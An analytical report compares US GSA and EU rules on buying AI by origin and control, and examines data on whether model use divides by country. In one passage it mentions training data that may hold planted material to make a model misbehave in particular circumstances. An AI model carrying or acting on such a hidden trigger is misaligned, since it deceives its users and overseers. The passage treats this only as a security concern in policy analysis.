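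Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Nvidia had a direct interest because it publishes open models and has built some of them, such as OpenReasoning-Nemotron, on Alibaba's Qwen.

### The final clause

GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a departure from an agency's regulations that applies to a whole category of contracts. It took effect on 19 October 2026 and will stay in force until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation. Turning it into a regulation requires another round of public comment. GSA planned to add it to the catalogue's terms on 6 November. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

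Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the final wording includes changes industry groups had asked for. The clause now applies only when the government buys an LLM product, or a product in which an LLM is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. A contractor's internal use is normally exempt, which should resolve most of the concern about research on foreign models. Contractors must pass the terms down only to suppliers that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this in its comments, writing that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

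The Alliance had asked GSA to remove the foreign-control rules for open-source components. GSA kept the rules but created an exemption that depends on how much a developer publishes. According to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a "fully open model" is one whose architecture, parameters, code and datasets are all available for public inspection. An "open-weight model" has public parameters, but its training code and data are not public. Contractors do not have to pass the requirements on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control down to suppliers of fully open models or open-source components. Open-weight models do not get this exemption, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

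One security argument for this distinction is that outsiders who can search the training data have a better chance of finding material planted there to make a model misbehave in particular circumstances. But the datasets are too large for anyone to read in full, and retraining the model to confirm that the published data produced it could cost millions of dollars. The exemption applies whether or not anyone inspects the data.

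The distinction also excludes nearly all the strongest open models from the exemption. The open releases from DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral are open-weight by GSA's definition, because their developers keep the training data private. OpenAI's open models are too, but OpenAI has little need for the exemption because it is an American company.

The practical effect of the missing exemption is harder to establish. Wiley reports that the final clause defines a subcontractor as a supplier that processes, transmits or handles government data. Alibaba does none of these things when an American company runs a downloaded copy of Qwen on its own servers, so there may be no supplier to whom the contractor could pass the terms, with or without an exemption. Any limit on using Qwen would then have to come from the contractor's own duties, which include "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors and responsibility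 for carrying out the clause. Will's list of changes since June includes none to the control criteria, so they probably remain much the same.

### One assistant under the three texts

Suppose a company in Virginia sells federal agencies an assistant that summarises long documents. The company downloaded a foreign open-weight model, fine-tuned it on American government documents, and runs it on servers there. No data leaves the country, and the original developer cannot switch the product off.

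Under the March draft, the company could not have used the assistant in a GSA contract because a non-US entity developed one of its components, the base model. The fine-tuning and the servers in Virginia would not have changed that.

Under the June draft, the result depended on where the base model came from. If it was Qwen, the Chinese government could not have compelled the Virginia company to hand over data, but the draft also ruled out core components developed by organisations under an adversary government's influence. An official would probably have put Alibaba, Qwen's developer, in that group, and the company would have been expected to prefer another model. A Mistral model would have avoided this problem, leaving the question of whether a company that only fine-tuned a model had "developed" it. If so, the assistant would have met the first criterion.

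The final clause covers the assistant because an agency is buying it to process government data. Qwen and the Mistral model are only open-weight, so neither qualifies for the exemption. If the June criteria still apply, the Qwen version remains difficult to sell and the Mistral version is probably acceptable. The company could also have started from Apertus, a Swiss model that appears to count as fully open because its developers released its training code and data.

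| Base model | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Chinese, open-weight) | Prohibited | Probably fails the adversary test | No exemption, and probably still fails |
| Mistral (French, open-weight) | Prohibited | Acceptable if fine-tuning counts as development | No exemption, but probably acceptable |
| Apertus (Swiss, fully open) | Prohibited | Acceptable if fine-tuning counts as development | Exempt from passing down the control terms |

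The change from an origin rule to a control rule may therefore have made little practical difference for the Qwen version. It helped the other two versions much more, as well as American companies that want to build on models from friendly countries.

### When the government rejects an American supplier

An American company can still lose federal business. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use its model Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government then ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts. The dispute was about who decides how the government may use a model, and Anthropic would have passed any nationality test in the GSA clause.

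The March draft would have given agencies a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes how the June draft narrowed that licence, and Jenner & Block note that the new licence covered only the purposes set out in each contract. The final clause allows the government to suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed its performance problems.

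Anthropic's exclusion did not last across the whole government. On 27 October GSA expanded a discount agreement that gives agencies 40% off usage charges for Claude models with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). The agreement is weaker evidence about the Pentagon, which also signs its own AI contracts. Any attempt to infer the effect of domestic preferences from the models that federal staff use would have to exclude this episode, because a model disappeared from some offices for reasons unrelated to its country of origin.

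### What the clause leaves untouched

The clause governs purchases made through GSA, not contracts that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies negotiate separately. The only AI it covers is LLM products, so it excludes software that only recognises objects in satellite images, for example. It normally does not apply to a contractor's internal tools, so a consultancy could use a Chinese model to plan its own work on a federal project unless the contracting officer decided otherwise or another rule prevented it.

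Private buyers are free to ignore federal procurement preferences. An American bank can build its customer service on Qwen, and a software company can sell one version of a product to the bank and another to the government. Federal business may still influence what the company offers everyone, especially if maintaining two versions costs more than replacing the foreign model.

GSA can also act against foreign products without relying on the AI clause. *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026), a notice about GSA's supply-chain rules, lists foreign ownership, control or influence among the risks that can lead GSA to remove a product temporarily while it investigates. If the supplier cannot reduce the risk, contracting officers may remove the product permanently or cancel the contract. GSA could therefore remove an open model from its catalogue even if the model qualifies for the AI clause's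 exemption.

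## The European Union: graded control and a scoring bonus

Two weeks before GSA published its June draft, the European Commission proposed a law with a similar aim, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), or CADA. It would sort cloud services (computing power and software provided over the internet) into four levels by how easily a foreign government or owner could interfere with them. Public bodies would have to buy services that reach the level their work requires. In some tenders, they would also have to award bidders points for contributing to Europe's cloud and AI industry. The levels are a control rule, but the points work more like an origin rule because they depend largely on where the technology comes from.

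CADA is still a proposal. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing updated on 18 November 2026, classed it as legislation in progress. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both have to approve it. The Council called for common criteria for sovereign cloud services in December 2025, so the governments wanted some version of the levels before CADA was proposed. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that members of the Parliament said in November 2026 that CADA should give Europe greater control over essential technologies and help its own industry grow. Inside Global Tech's legal analysis, *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), predicts that the levels will be among the main points of dispute when the two institutions negotiate a final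 text.

Even if CADA were agreed quickly, it would take years to change what ministries use. The rules would apply one year after the law enters into force, and a body that has to change its provider could take up to 12 months more. If the law entered into force in July 2027, some ministries could keep their present services until mid-2029. CADA therefore can't explain which models European governments use today, unless buyers are already preparing for it.

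### Who needs which level

Every public body that buys a cloud service for its own use would need at least level 1. Whether it needed a higher level would depend on a risk assessment, which each member state would repeat at least every two years. Officials would identify the activities that help preserve public order, in fields such as defence, policing, energy and health, and assign each to level 2, 3 or 4. They would have to consider how sensitive the data is and what would happen if a foreign government read it or interrupted the service.

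Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* notes that these assessments remain up to the member states. However, the Commission could set the level itself if it found a country's choice inadequate.

The Commission expects most public services will not need the highest levels. A library catalogue might need only level 1, for instance, and a police evidence archive level 3. In exceptional cases, a buyer could ignore the required level if no recognised service can do the job, a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or compliance would be disproportionately expensive.

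The criteria appear in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). They are cumulative, so a level 3 service must also meet the criteria for levels 1 and 2.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Provider, servers and data in the EU, unless the buyer asks otherwise for servers or data | Staff and technical support also in the EU | As level 2 | As level 2 |
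| Ownership | Foreign control allowed | Foreign control allowed with safeguards against access and disruption | No foreign control, except from associated countries | No foreign control |
| Staff | No nationality rule | EU citizens if the buyer requires it | EU citizens | EU citizens |
| Software | Up-to-date cybersecurity | Full list of components, remote interference blocked, audits of security-relevant foreign code | As level 2 | No foreign control over how components develop |
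| Assessment | By the provider | By an independent auditor | By an independent auditor | By an independent auditor |

Level 1 keeps the market open to American companies, and Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud should reach it. A foreign-controlled provider would also have to guarantee that its home country does not require it to report new software flaws to that country's authorities.

American providers would start to have trouble at level 2. They would have to show that their safeguards stop the US government from reading customers' data or interrupting the service, and that an American parent cannot make the European company apply US sanctions that have no basis in European law. The Commission writes in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's reasoning, that the special versions cloud companies have launched for Europe "do not address the core sovereignty issues".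 An auditor who agreed would fail many of these versions at level 2.

At level 3, the provider must be free of foreign control, and safeguards are no longer enough. EU law defines control as the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies. France's SecNumCloud qualification sets fixed caps on foreign shareholdings, whereas CADA's auditors would trace shares to their ultimate owners and look for vetoes, rights to appoint directors, and commercial or financial ties. A foreign investor with 20% of the shares and a veto over strategy could therefore count as controlling a provider, while one with 45% and no special rights might not.

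Level 4 adds a software test, which excludes components if a foreign company can materially influence their technical evolution, security fixes or long-term maintenance. S3NS, which runs Google's technology under mainly French ownership, could plausibly pass the ownership test at level 3 but would probably fail at level 4. None of the levels covers hardware, so even a level 4 service could run on Nvidia's chips.

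### The exception for associated countries

The Commission could open level 3 to companies from selected countries outside the EU. To qualify, a country would have to meet all of these conditions:

- The EU has formally found its protection of personal data adequate.
- It has no measures for controlling providers that conflict with EU rules on lawful access to non-personal data.
- It has no measures to make a provider degrade or interrupt a service, or apply sanctions that lack a basis in European law.
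- It has no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology.
- Its market is open to EU cloud companies.
- It gives EU-controlled companies equivalent access to public contracts for cloud services.

Companies from an approved country would still have to prove that they have the safeguards against foreign interference that level 2 requires.

The United States would struggle to qualify. The CLOUD Act gives its authorities a way to obtain data held in Europe. Later in June, the US government also ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from Fable, which showed that it has the kind of power the fourth condition rules out. Anthropic is an AI developer rather than a cloud company, but a European official would have little reason to assume that cloud companies are safe from a similar order.

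Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom look like better candidates. The Commission discussed its options with all three while preparing the proposal, and all three have an adequacy decision. But the conditions, taken literally, are hard for almost any country to meet, because most governments can order companies to obey their sanctions or suspend a service in an emergency. The exception will be of little use unless the Commission interprets the conditions generously.

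An AI developer from a country without this status could still supply a level 3 service if someone else operated it. Suppose STACKIT, Schwarz Group's German cloud, ran a Cohere model and gave Cohere no access to sensitive data. The auditor would examine who controls STACKIT, and Canada's status would probably not matter.

### A Chinese model on a European cloud

The levels grade the cloud service, not the model, with one possible exception at level 4. In recital 10, the Commission counts remote access to an AI system as a cloud service but says the AI system itself "and its underlying model are excluded" from the definition.

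Suppose a French-owned cloud company downloads Alibaba's Qwen model and offers it to ministries as a chat assistant. The servers are in Lyon, the staff are French citizens, and the rest of the software is European. Level 1 has no requirement about who trained the model. Levels 2 and 3 forbid using the service's data to train AI systems that foreign organisations operate, but Alibaba never receives the data. The provider must also block any remote feature that could allow tampering with the service, but downloaded parameters do not connect to their developer by themselves. The assistant could therefore reach level 3.

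Level 4 is less certain. The annexes cover software, which EU law defines as computer code, and may not cover a model's parameters, which are numbers rather than instructions. If a court did treat Qwen as a software component, the provider would have to show that Alibaba has no effective control over its design, development or maintenance. This would be difficult, because Alibaba designed and trained the model and decides what goes into the next version. The provider could reply that it has frozen its copy and will maintain it alone, although few cloud companies could correct a serious flaw in a large model without help. Recital 10 supports leaving the model out, but recitals only guide interpretation, and the annexes contain no explicit exemption for models. The Parliament and the Council could settle this by adding one.

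Mistral's models are European, but one running on Microsoft's cloud could not reach level 3 because an American company controls the service. Qwen, a Chinese model, could reach level 3 on the French cloud. GSA's June draft applied its test of control to the model itself, so it would probably have counted against Qwen wherever the model ran.

The levels could still influence which models public bodies use. A closed model can reach level 3 only if its developer lets an EU-controlled company run a copy and keeps no access to sensitive data. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access through their own services and the large American clouds. Open-weight models need no such cooperation, so a ministry that requires level 3 might end up choosing between Mistral's models and foreign open-weight ones, some of them Chinese. The ministry could reject the Chinese models on security grounds, and the EU is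 separately revising its Cybersecurity Act to address supply-chain risks. CADA's auditors would check who controls the service and where its data goes, but they would not test what the model can do, so their audits would not help the ministry judge whether a model is dangerous.

Under another article, governments are asked to encourage public bodies to use open-source components, taking account of security, cost and performance. The article does not oblige anyone to choose open source, although its heading includes "open source first", and it makes no distinction by nationality. Here too, it is unclear whether open-weight models count as open source, because the EU's definition of an open-source licence requires access to source code, which the developers of these models often keep private.

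### Points for Union added value

The model's origin does count under a separate article, on tenders for "innovative" cloud services and AI systems. As part of the quality score, buyers would have to assess a bidder's "Union added value", meaning its contribution to a European cloud and AI ecosystem. They would consider whether the bidder strengthens the EU's supply chain, uses technology developed in the EU (explicitly including models), carries out innovation that benefits European industry, and runs the service on European hardware where possible. A product built on Mistral, even one sold by an American company, could therefore earn points that one built on Qwen could not.

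CADA does not define "innovative", and the recital on added value does not use the word. A buyer of an ordinary chat assistant could argue that the article does not apply. Where it does apply, the article sets no weight for the criterion. In recital 67, the European Commission suggests that buyers could consider a maximum of 15 points out of 120, or 12.5% of the total.

Suppose a hospital authority follows this suggestion when buying an AI system to draft discharge letters. An American bidder has the better product and leads by 10 points on the criteria other than added value. Its small research team in Dublin earns it 2 points for added value. Its EU competitor uses a French model and develops its software in Germany, but depends on American chips. It gets 13 points for added value and wins by 1 point overall.

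| | American bidder | EU bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Other criteria (105 points) | 90 | 80 |
| Union added value (15 points) | 2 | 13 |
| Total (120 points) | 92 | 93 |

The EU bidder wins by 1 point. If the American bidder moved enough of its development to Europe to earn 2 more points, it would win by 94 to 93. If it instead scored 96 on the other criteria, 16 more than its competitor, it would win by 96 to 95 even if the EU bidder earned all 15 points for added value and it earned none.

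The bonus looks bigger when expressed as a price difference. Suppose that the two products are equally good and that 40 of the 105 other points are for price, under the earlier formula that gives the cheapest bid full marks. An 11-point advantage on added value would then let the EU bidder charge up to about 38% more than its competitor and still win. The full 15 points would offset a price 60% higher, while China's 20% price deduction offsets a price at most 25% higher. If 60 points were for price instead, an 11-point advantage would offset a price only about 22% higher.

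The same article also requires the criterion to be "ancillary and not decisive in the award of the contract", which is hard to reconcile with the hospital's tender, where added value decided the winner. But if this condition prevented the points from ever changing the winner, they would have no purpose. The Commission presumably means that the criterion should carry a low weight, but a losing bidder could ask a court to take the words literally.

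The points are also harder to defend under trade law than the levels. For the levels, the Commission relies on the WTO procurement agreement's exception for measures necessary to protect public order, which is separate from the national security exception. This is why "public order" appears so often in the proposal. The argument is plausible for a police database that a foreign government could read or shut down, but much weaker for points that reward research or chip manufacturing in Europe, neither of which makes a patient's records safer. The added-value criterion also looks a lot like the demand for local content that the agreement forbids.

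### The case for CADA and the objections

The European Commission bases its case partly on market share. EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three foreign companies now control more than 70%. These figures support the claim that many public bodies would have few alternatives if an American provider stopped serving them. They do not show that European companies shrank, because the market grew quickly and a company can lose share while its sales rise. They also cover cloud companies rather than AI developers.

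The Commission also wants to replace a growing collection of national schemes. A provider selling sensitive services in several member states may have to satisfy different tests in each. Under CADA, the authority in the provider's home state would recognise the provider's level, the other states would have 60 days to object, and the result would then be valid throughout the EU. This would remove barriers between member states, but the law would also add a barrier for providers from outside the EU.

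That barrier could eventually affect private buyers too. The Commission expects regulated industries to copy the requirements that governments set, and CADA would let companies in critical sectors such as banking and energy carry out similar assessments. In justified cases, the Commission could make assessments and protective measures compulsory for these companies, which would give the levels a much larger effect than they would have through public purchasing alone.

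The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave a negative second opinion on the assessment supporting the proposal, as recorded in *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The board then allowed a version submitted on 30 April 2026 to proceed but still asked for improvements.

According to European Parliament Research, several EU stakeholders support CADA, while others, mostly from outside the EU, worry about market access and consider the proposal discriminatory. The Commission calls its framework non-discriminatory. That description is fair for level 1, which companies of any nationality can reach through an EU subsidiary, but less convincing for level 4, where a foreign-controlled provider fails however good its safeguards are. The Commission's best argument is that no technical measure releases a parent company from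 its duty to obey its own government. If so, the same applies at level 2, where the Commission accepts safeguards. It can defend the difference only by arguing that the data at level 2 is less important and does not justify excluding foreign companies.

Europeans who want to rely much less on American technology have reasons to find the proposal too weak. Amazon can qualify at level 1, which may be all that most public bodies need. A ministry can avoid the rules by showing that a European service costs disproportionately more, and the bonus in tenders cannot offset a large lead in quality. But if any of these rules were tightened and few companies could meet them, public bodies would pay more or use worse services, and more of them would ask for exceptions.

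Some European critics object to how fast CADA would spread AI, whoever supplies it. The proposal would require national strategies to follow an "AI first" principle, which urges organisations to consider how AI could change their work. Cattan (2026), in *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'*, argues that the Commission is falling into Big Tech's trap by adopting this principle, and welcomes a Parliament report that pushes back. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU's institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, warns that people and institutions could gradually lose the ability to oversee AI systems or work without them. A ministry could come to depend on a level 4 service in this way as easily as on an American one.

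## Whether the use of models is dividing by country

GSA's clause and CADA are too recent to explain much about which models people use today, so if use is already dividing by country, the causes are older. Fragmentation means that different countries use different models, with few widely used across borders. Politicians and sellers often treat fragmentation as a fact but rarely say how they would measure it.

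### Home share and overlap

A country's home share is the part of its AI spending or use that goes to domestic models. If French ministries spend €10 million on models and €4 million of that goes to Mistral, their home share is 40%. The figure can mislead when a country exports its models. Suppose offices in the United States and Germany both spend 90% of their budgets on OpenAI's models and the rest on Mistral's. The American home share is 90% and the German one is zero, even though both use the same models in the same proportions.

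Overlap avoids this problem. Each model has a share of use in country A and a share in country B, and the overlap is the sum of the smaller share for each model. It runs from 0% (no model in common) to 100% (identical shares). Use is fragmented if most pairs of countries have a low overlap.

Whether the use of models is dividing by country depends on what counts as the same model. If local developers in two hypothetical countries each fine-tuned a national assistant from Alibaba's Qwen, the countries could be counted as using the same model or different ones.

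| Product | Share in A | Share in B | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| A's national assistant (from Qwen) | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| B's national assistant (from Qwen) | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral's model | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The overlap is 40% by product but 70% by underlying model, because both countries use Qwen for at least 30% of their work. If each country required everything to run in its own data centres, they would share no hosts. Use can therefore divide by supplier, host or underlying model without dividing by the other two. For example, an American company that sells an assistant built on a Chinese model raises the American home share by supplier and lowers it by underlying model.

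Spending and use can also show different patterns. Developers measure use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a cheap model can process many tokens for little money.

### What governments buy

Canada is a useful case for comparing a government's stated plans with its purchases. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which used simulated citizens to test reactions to Canada's national AI strategy, lists plans for a public supercomputer by 2031, domestic cloud services and data centres, all under Canadian control. The government also plans a C$500 million fund to help Canadian AI companies grow, possibly by buying shares in them.

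The best record of what federal bodies use is a register that the government published in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it. Government staff had developed 43.3% of them and outside vendors 38.1%, while 6.1% came from open-source development. Microsoft stood out among the vendors with 46 systems, which is 11% of the register and about 30% of the systems from vendors. In an August 2026 report on the study, samsearch, a company that sells software to government contractors, gave Microsoft's share of the register as 46%, apparently mistaking the number of systems for a percentage.

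Das and colleagues conclude that Canada's reliance on foreign technology undermines its claims to sovereignty. The register supports the claim of reliance, but it can't show what share of the government's AI use is Canadian. It counts systems rather than dollars or users, so a small pilot weighs as much as a tool that screens travellers at every border crossing. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appear in it, and it omits Chinook, which immigration officers use to process visa applications. Some vendors are Canadian, including Toronto-based Thomson Reuters, which supplies the justice department's legal research tool, Westlaw.

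The in-house systems are even harder to classify. Staff at the broadcasting and telecoms regulator built CANChat, a chat assistant that several other departments have adopted or adapted. The register records each system's developer and vendor but doesn't list the underlying language model separately, so software that a department writes around an American model will look domestic. The register also predates the government's October 2026 investment in Cohere, so it can't show whether officials have since bought more from the company.

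Some public buyers in Europe have been slower to buy European than their leaders' speeches suggest. Computer Weekly's *Europe’s sovereignty ambitions stall at the procurement desk* (2026), a report from a summit in Munich held by the software company Nextcloud, argues that purchasing decisions, not technology, will determine whether EU laws change anything. Nextcloud sells a European alternative to American office software and would gain if officials switched. France is the clearest exception, since its assistant for about a million state employees appears to use a Mistral model. That must have raised the share of the French government's AI use that goes to French models. The British government, by contrast, has signed agreements with three of the largest American developers.

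### A forecast for the G20

The research firm Forrester expected governments to go much further. Its *Predictions 2026* forecast that half of the G20, a group of large economies, would "mandate domestically tuned AI models for public‑sector services" that year. It cited the EU AI Act, the IndiaAI Mission, Japan's AI Promotion Act and an American executive order as signs of a growing preference for sovereign AI.

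With less than a month of 2026 left, the forecast has very probably not come true. The G20 has 19 member countries plus the EU and the African Union, so half is about ten. China comes close to a mandate, because its approval rules and the absence of the main American services leave officials with domestic models. France comes close for its staff assistant. The United States could be added because of the GSA clause, although that clause limits foreign control and does not require domestic tuning. Canada, India, Japan and South Korea subsidise or try out national models but do not require them. Nobody seems to have published a full count, and a rule in Indonesia or Saudi Arabia could easily escape notice, but the forecast would need about seven such rules to be correct.

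Forrester's evidence was weak because the EU AI Act regulates systems by risk and applies to European and foreign suppliers alike, and the IndiaAI Mission mainly pays for computing power and development. The forecast also concerned the tuning of models rather than their origin. If Brazil required every ministry to use a model that Brazilians had fine-tuned, the ministries could all use versions of Llama, an American open-weight model made by Meta. Ten such mandates would have divided suppliers by country while leaving the underlying models much the same.

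### What American companies pay for and what they use

Companies often say they want something vaguer than domestic models. Hale (2026), in *Half of UK businesses say AI fears mean they want more control*, reports a wish among UK businesses for more control over data. A British company can get this control by running a Chinese or American open-weight model on its own servers, so the finding is weak evidence of which country's models British companies will choose.

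Spending data exist mainly for the United States. On 3 November 2026, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures published a survey it had commissioned from the pollster Morning Consult, which questioned 400 decision-makers at American companies between 8 and 26 September. Together, the respondents control more than $4 billion of AI spending. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has a stake in the market it describes. It estimates total corporate spending on AI at $177 billion, but the respondents control only about 2% of that, so the estimate must involve a good deal of extrapolation.

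The most widely reported result was that Chinese models account for 89% of American companies' spending on open-weight models. *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), lists the shares as 61% for Moonshot AI's Kimi, 15% for DeepSeek and 11% for Z.ai's GLM. Llama, the most popular Western model in the category, has 7%.

Those numbers describe a small part of the market. Open-weight models account for only 4% of American companies' spending on models, according to *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). Chinese models therefore receive about 3.6% of these companies' total model spending (89% of 4%). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take 69% of all corporate AI spending, up from 50% a year earlier. By spending, American models' share of their home market is very high, and the leading American companies are increasing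 their lead.

Open-weight models have a larger share of use than of spending because they are cheaper. They process 19% of tokens, up from 11% a year before, and cost about $0.13 per million tokens on average, compared with about $0.70 for closed models. At those prices, a typical 100 million tokens would cost 19 × $0.13 = $2.47 for the open models and 81 × $0.70 = $56.70 for the closed ones, so the open models would make up 4% of the bill. If Chinese models have the same share of open-weight tokens as of open-weight spending, they process about 17% of American companies' tokens.

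Reports of a much larger Chinese share usually come from OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, from the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), reports that Chinese models processed about 58% of American companies' tokens on the platform in the summer of 2026, and briefly 63% in early July. 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*, on the same site, gives a peak of 46%. The articles may use different dates or different ways of identifying American customers. Both put the share below 10% in early 2025, so it clearly rose, though the size of the increase is uncertain.

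| What is counted | Chinese models' share among American companies |
|---|---|
| Spending on open-weight models | 89% |
| Spending on all models | About 3.6% |
| Tokens, all models | About 17% (estimate) |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, summer 2026 | 46% to 63% at the peak |

OpenRouter's customers are not typical. The platform makes it easy to compare prices and switch, which appeals to developers who want a cheap model. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. OpenRouter is also fairly small. In the week of 2 to 8 November it processed 210 trillion tokens worldwide, or about 900 trillion a month, while Menlo estimates that open-weight models alone process about 2,900 trillion a month.

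*Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese models accounted for 86.74 trillion of the platform's 172 trillion tokens in one October week, and American models for 18.97 trillion. That leaves about 66 trillion tokens, more than a third, attributed to neither country. Few other countries have models that popular, so the national figures more likely cover only the models near the top of the ranking. That would also make the ratio between the two countries unreliable.

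### Why American companies choose Chinese models

Price is the main reason. An analyst at OpenRouter told CNBC that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Lindy, a 25-person start-up in San Francisco, was paying more for Claude than for its entire staff. It switched to DeepSeek in June 2026 and says its costs fell by about 95%, with the same success rate and slightly slower responses. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for its engineers and nearly halved its AI spending.

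Control is another reason. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, observed that businesses increasingly want cheaper AI that they can run and customise themselves, and that this often means a Chinese model. Advocates of sovereign AI usually cite the same desire for control as a reason to choose a domestic supplier, but American companies that want both control and a low price have more often chosen Kimi or DeepSeek.

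Counting suppliers misses much of this use. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding assistant, built on a Chinese open-weight model and used the American company Fireworks for computing infrastructure. A programmer who pays for Cursor buys from an American supplier and may never learn where the model came from. The 89% figure also does not mean that 89% of spending goes to China. 凤凰网 points out that the model developers are not making the money. A company that runs a downloaded copy of Kimi on American servers pays the owner of the servers.

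Even Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing partner, considered such an arrangement. In June, *Microsoft considers DeepSeek as OpenAI costs mount* (Liang, 2026) reported that Microsoft might offer a fine-tuned DeepSeek V4 in Copilot Cowork, one of its business products. A year earlier, Microsoft had banned its own employees from using DeepSeek. The two positions are compatible if Microsoft, like the governments that banned DeepSeek, was mainly worried about DeepSeek's own service.

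### American companies that sell sovereignty abroad

Outside the United States and China, many governments buy "sovereign" AI from American companies. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 25 countries with Nvidia "AI factories" (ready-made data centres for AI) and 18 partnerships under OpenAI for Countries, a programme that adapts the company's models and services to national needs. About half of the OpenAI partnerships involve large computing projects, and six deal only with education.

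These deals affect the measures differently. An OpenAI partnership that includes a local data centre moves hosting into the country, but the country still uses OpenAI's models. If Norway and the United Arab Emirates both signed up, they would share fewer data centres and possibly more models than before. The buyer of an Nvidia data centre can choose which model to run, such as a national model, Llama or Kimi, but all of them will run on American-designed chips.

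National models are often built on foreign ones. Meinhardt and colleagues list developers that target local languages, such as Widelabs in Brazil, Awarri in Nigeria and QazCode in Kazakhstan, and find that the dominant approach to localisation is to adapt American open-weight models. Their review was not comprehensive, and they give no percentage. The finding is also in slight tension with the popularity of Chinese open models among American companies and with Singapore's decision to build on Qwen. Developers who started in 2024 had good reasons to pick Llama, but those who start now may choose differently.

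Counting base models instead of national labels also has a drawback, because fine-tuning can change what a model knows, how well it handles a language and which requests it refuses. Two models fine-tuned from Llama may share a hidden weakness and still respond differently to the same question.

### The line between American and Chinese models

The strongest evidence of a geographical split comes from chatbot use in the second half of 2025. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. DeepSeek use was low in North America and Europe.

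These shares limit how large the overlap can be. If DeepSeek has 5% of a country's market, the top of the lowest band on Microsoft's map, that country's overlap with China is at most 16%. DeepSeek contributes at most 5 points, and other chatbots contribute at most 11 because they have only 11% of the Chinese market. The overlap between China and Russia is between 43% and 54%. These figures treat all of DeepSeek's models as one, and a finer count could only lower them.

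Microsoft bases its estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. The adjustment is probably least reliable where those products least represent what people use. The figure for China looks too high, since ByteDance's chatbot Doubao was at least as popular there by some counts. But Doubao is also Chinese, so correcting the figure would not make China's use of models look any more like the West's.

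Public purchasing explains little of this. Microsoft attributes the pattern to DeepSeek's free chatbot, its promotion by Chinese companies, and restrictions on American services. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) adds that in many places where DeepSeek was popular, it was the default chatbot on phones from companies such as Huawei. In Africa, where governments have mostly not restricted American chatbots, Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use was two to four times as high as in other regions. South Koreans hardly used it, and their country had become the second-largest market for ChatGPT subscriptions.

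The division is also uneven. Chinese users have little access to the leading American models, but American companies can download Chinese ones, and many do. A full separation into two blocs would require Americans to stop using Chinese models such as Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM.

### Ergo and the American alternative

On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) describes Amazon as pitching it to businesses that want an American alternative to Chinese models. *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model* (Moore, 2026) links the launch to worries about a crackdown. Wired magazine has reported that the US government may restrict Chinese AI companies.

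Amazon's own launch post relies mostly on speed, cost and control. Nationality enters through the rankings, where Amazon (2026) places Ergo first among "U.S. open-weights models" on all seven coding tests it reports. The qualification matters because Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on several of them:

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's private coding tasks | 65.4% | 58.6% |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2% | 77.9% |
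| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 46.2% | 63.3% |
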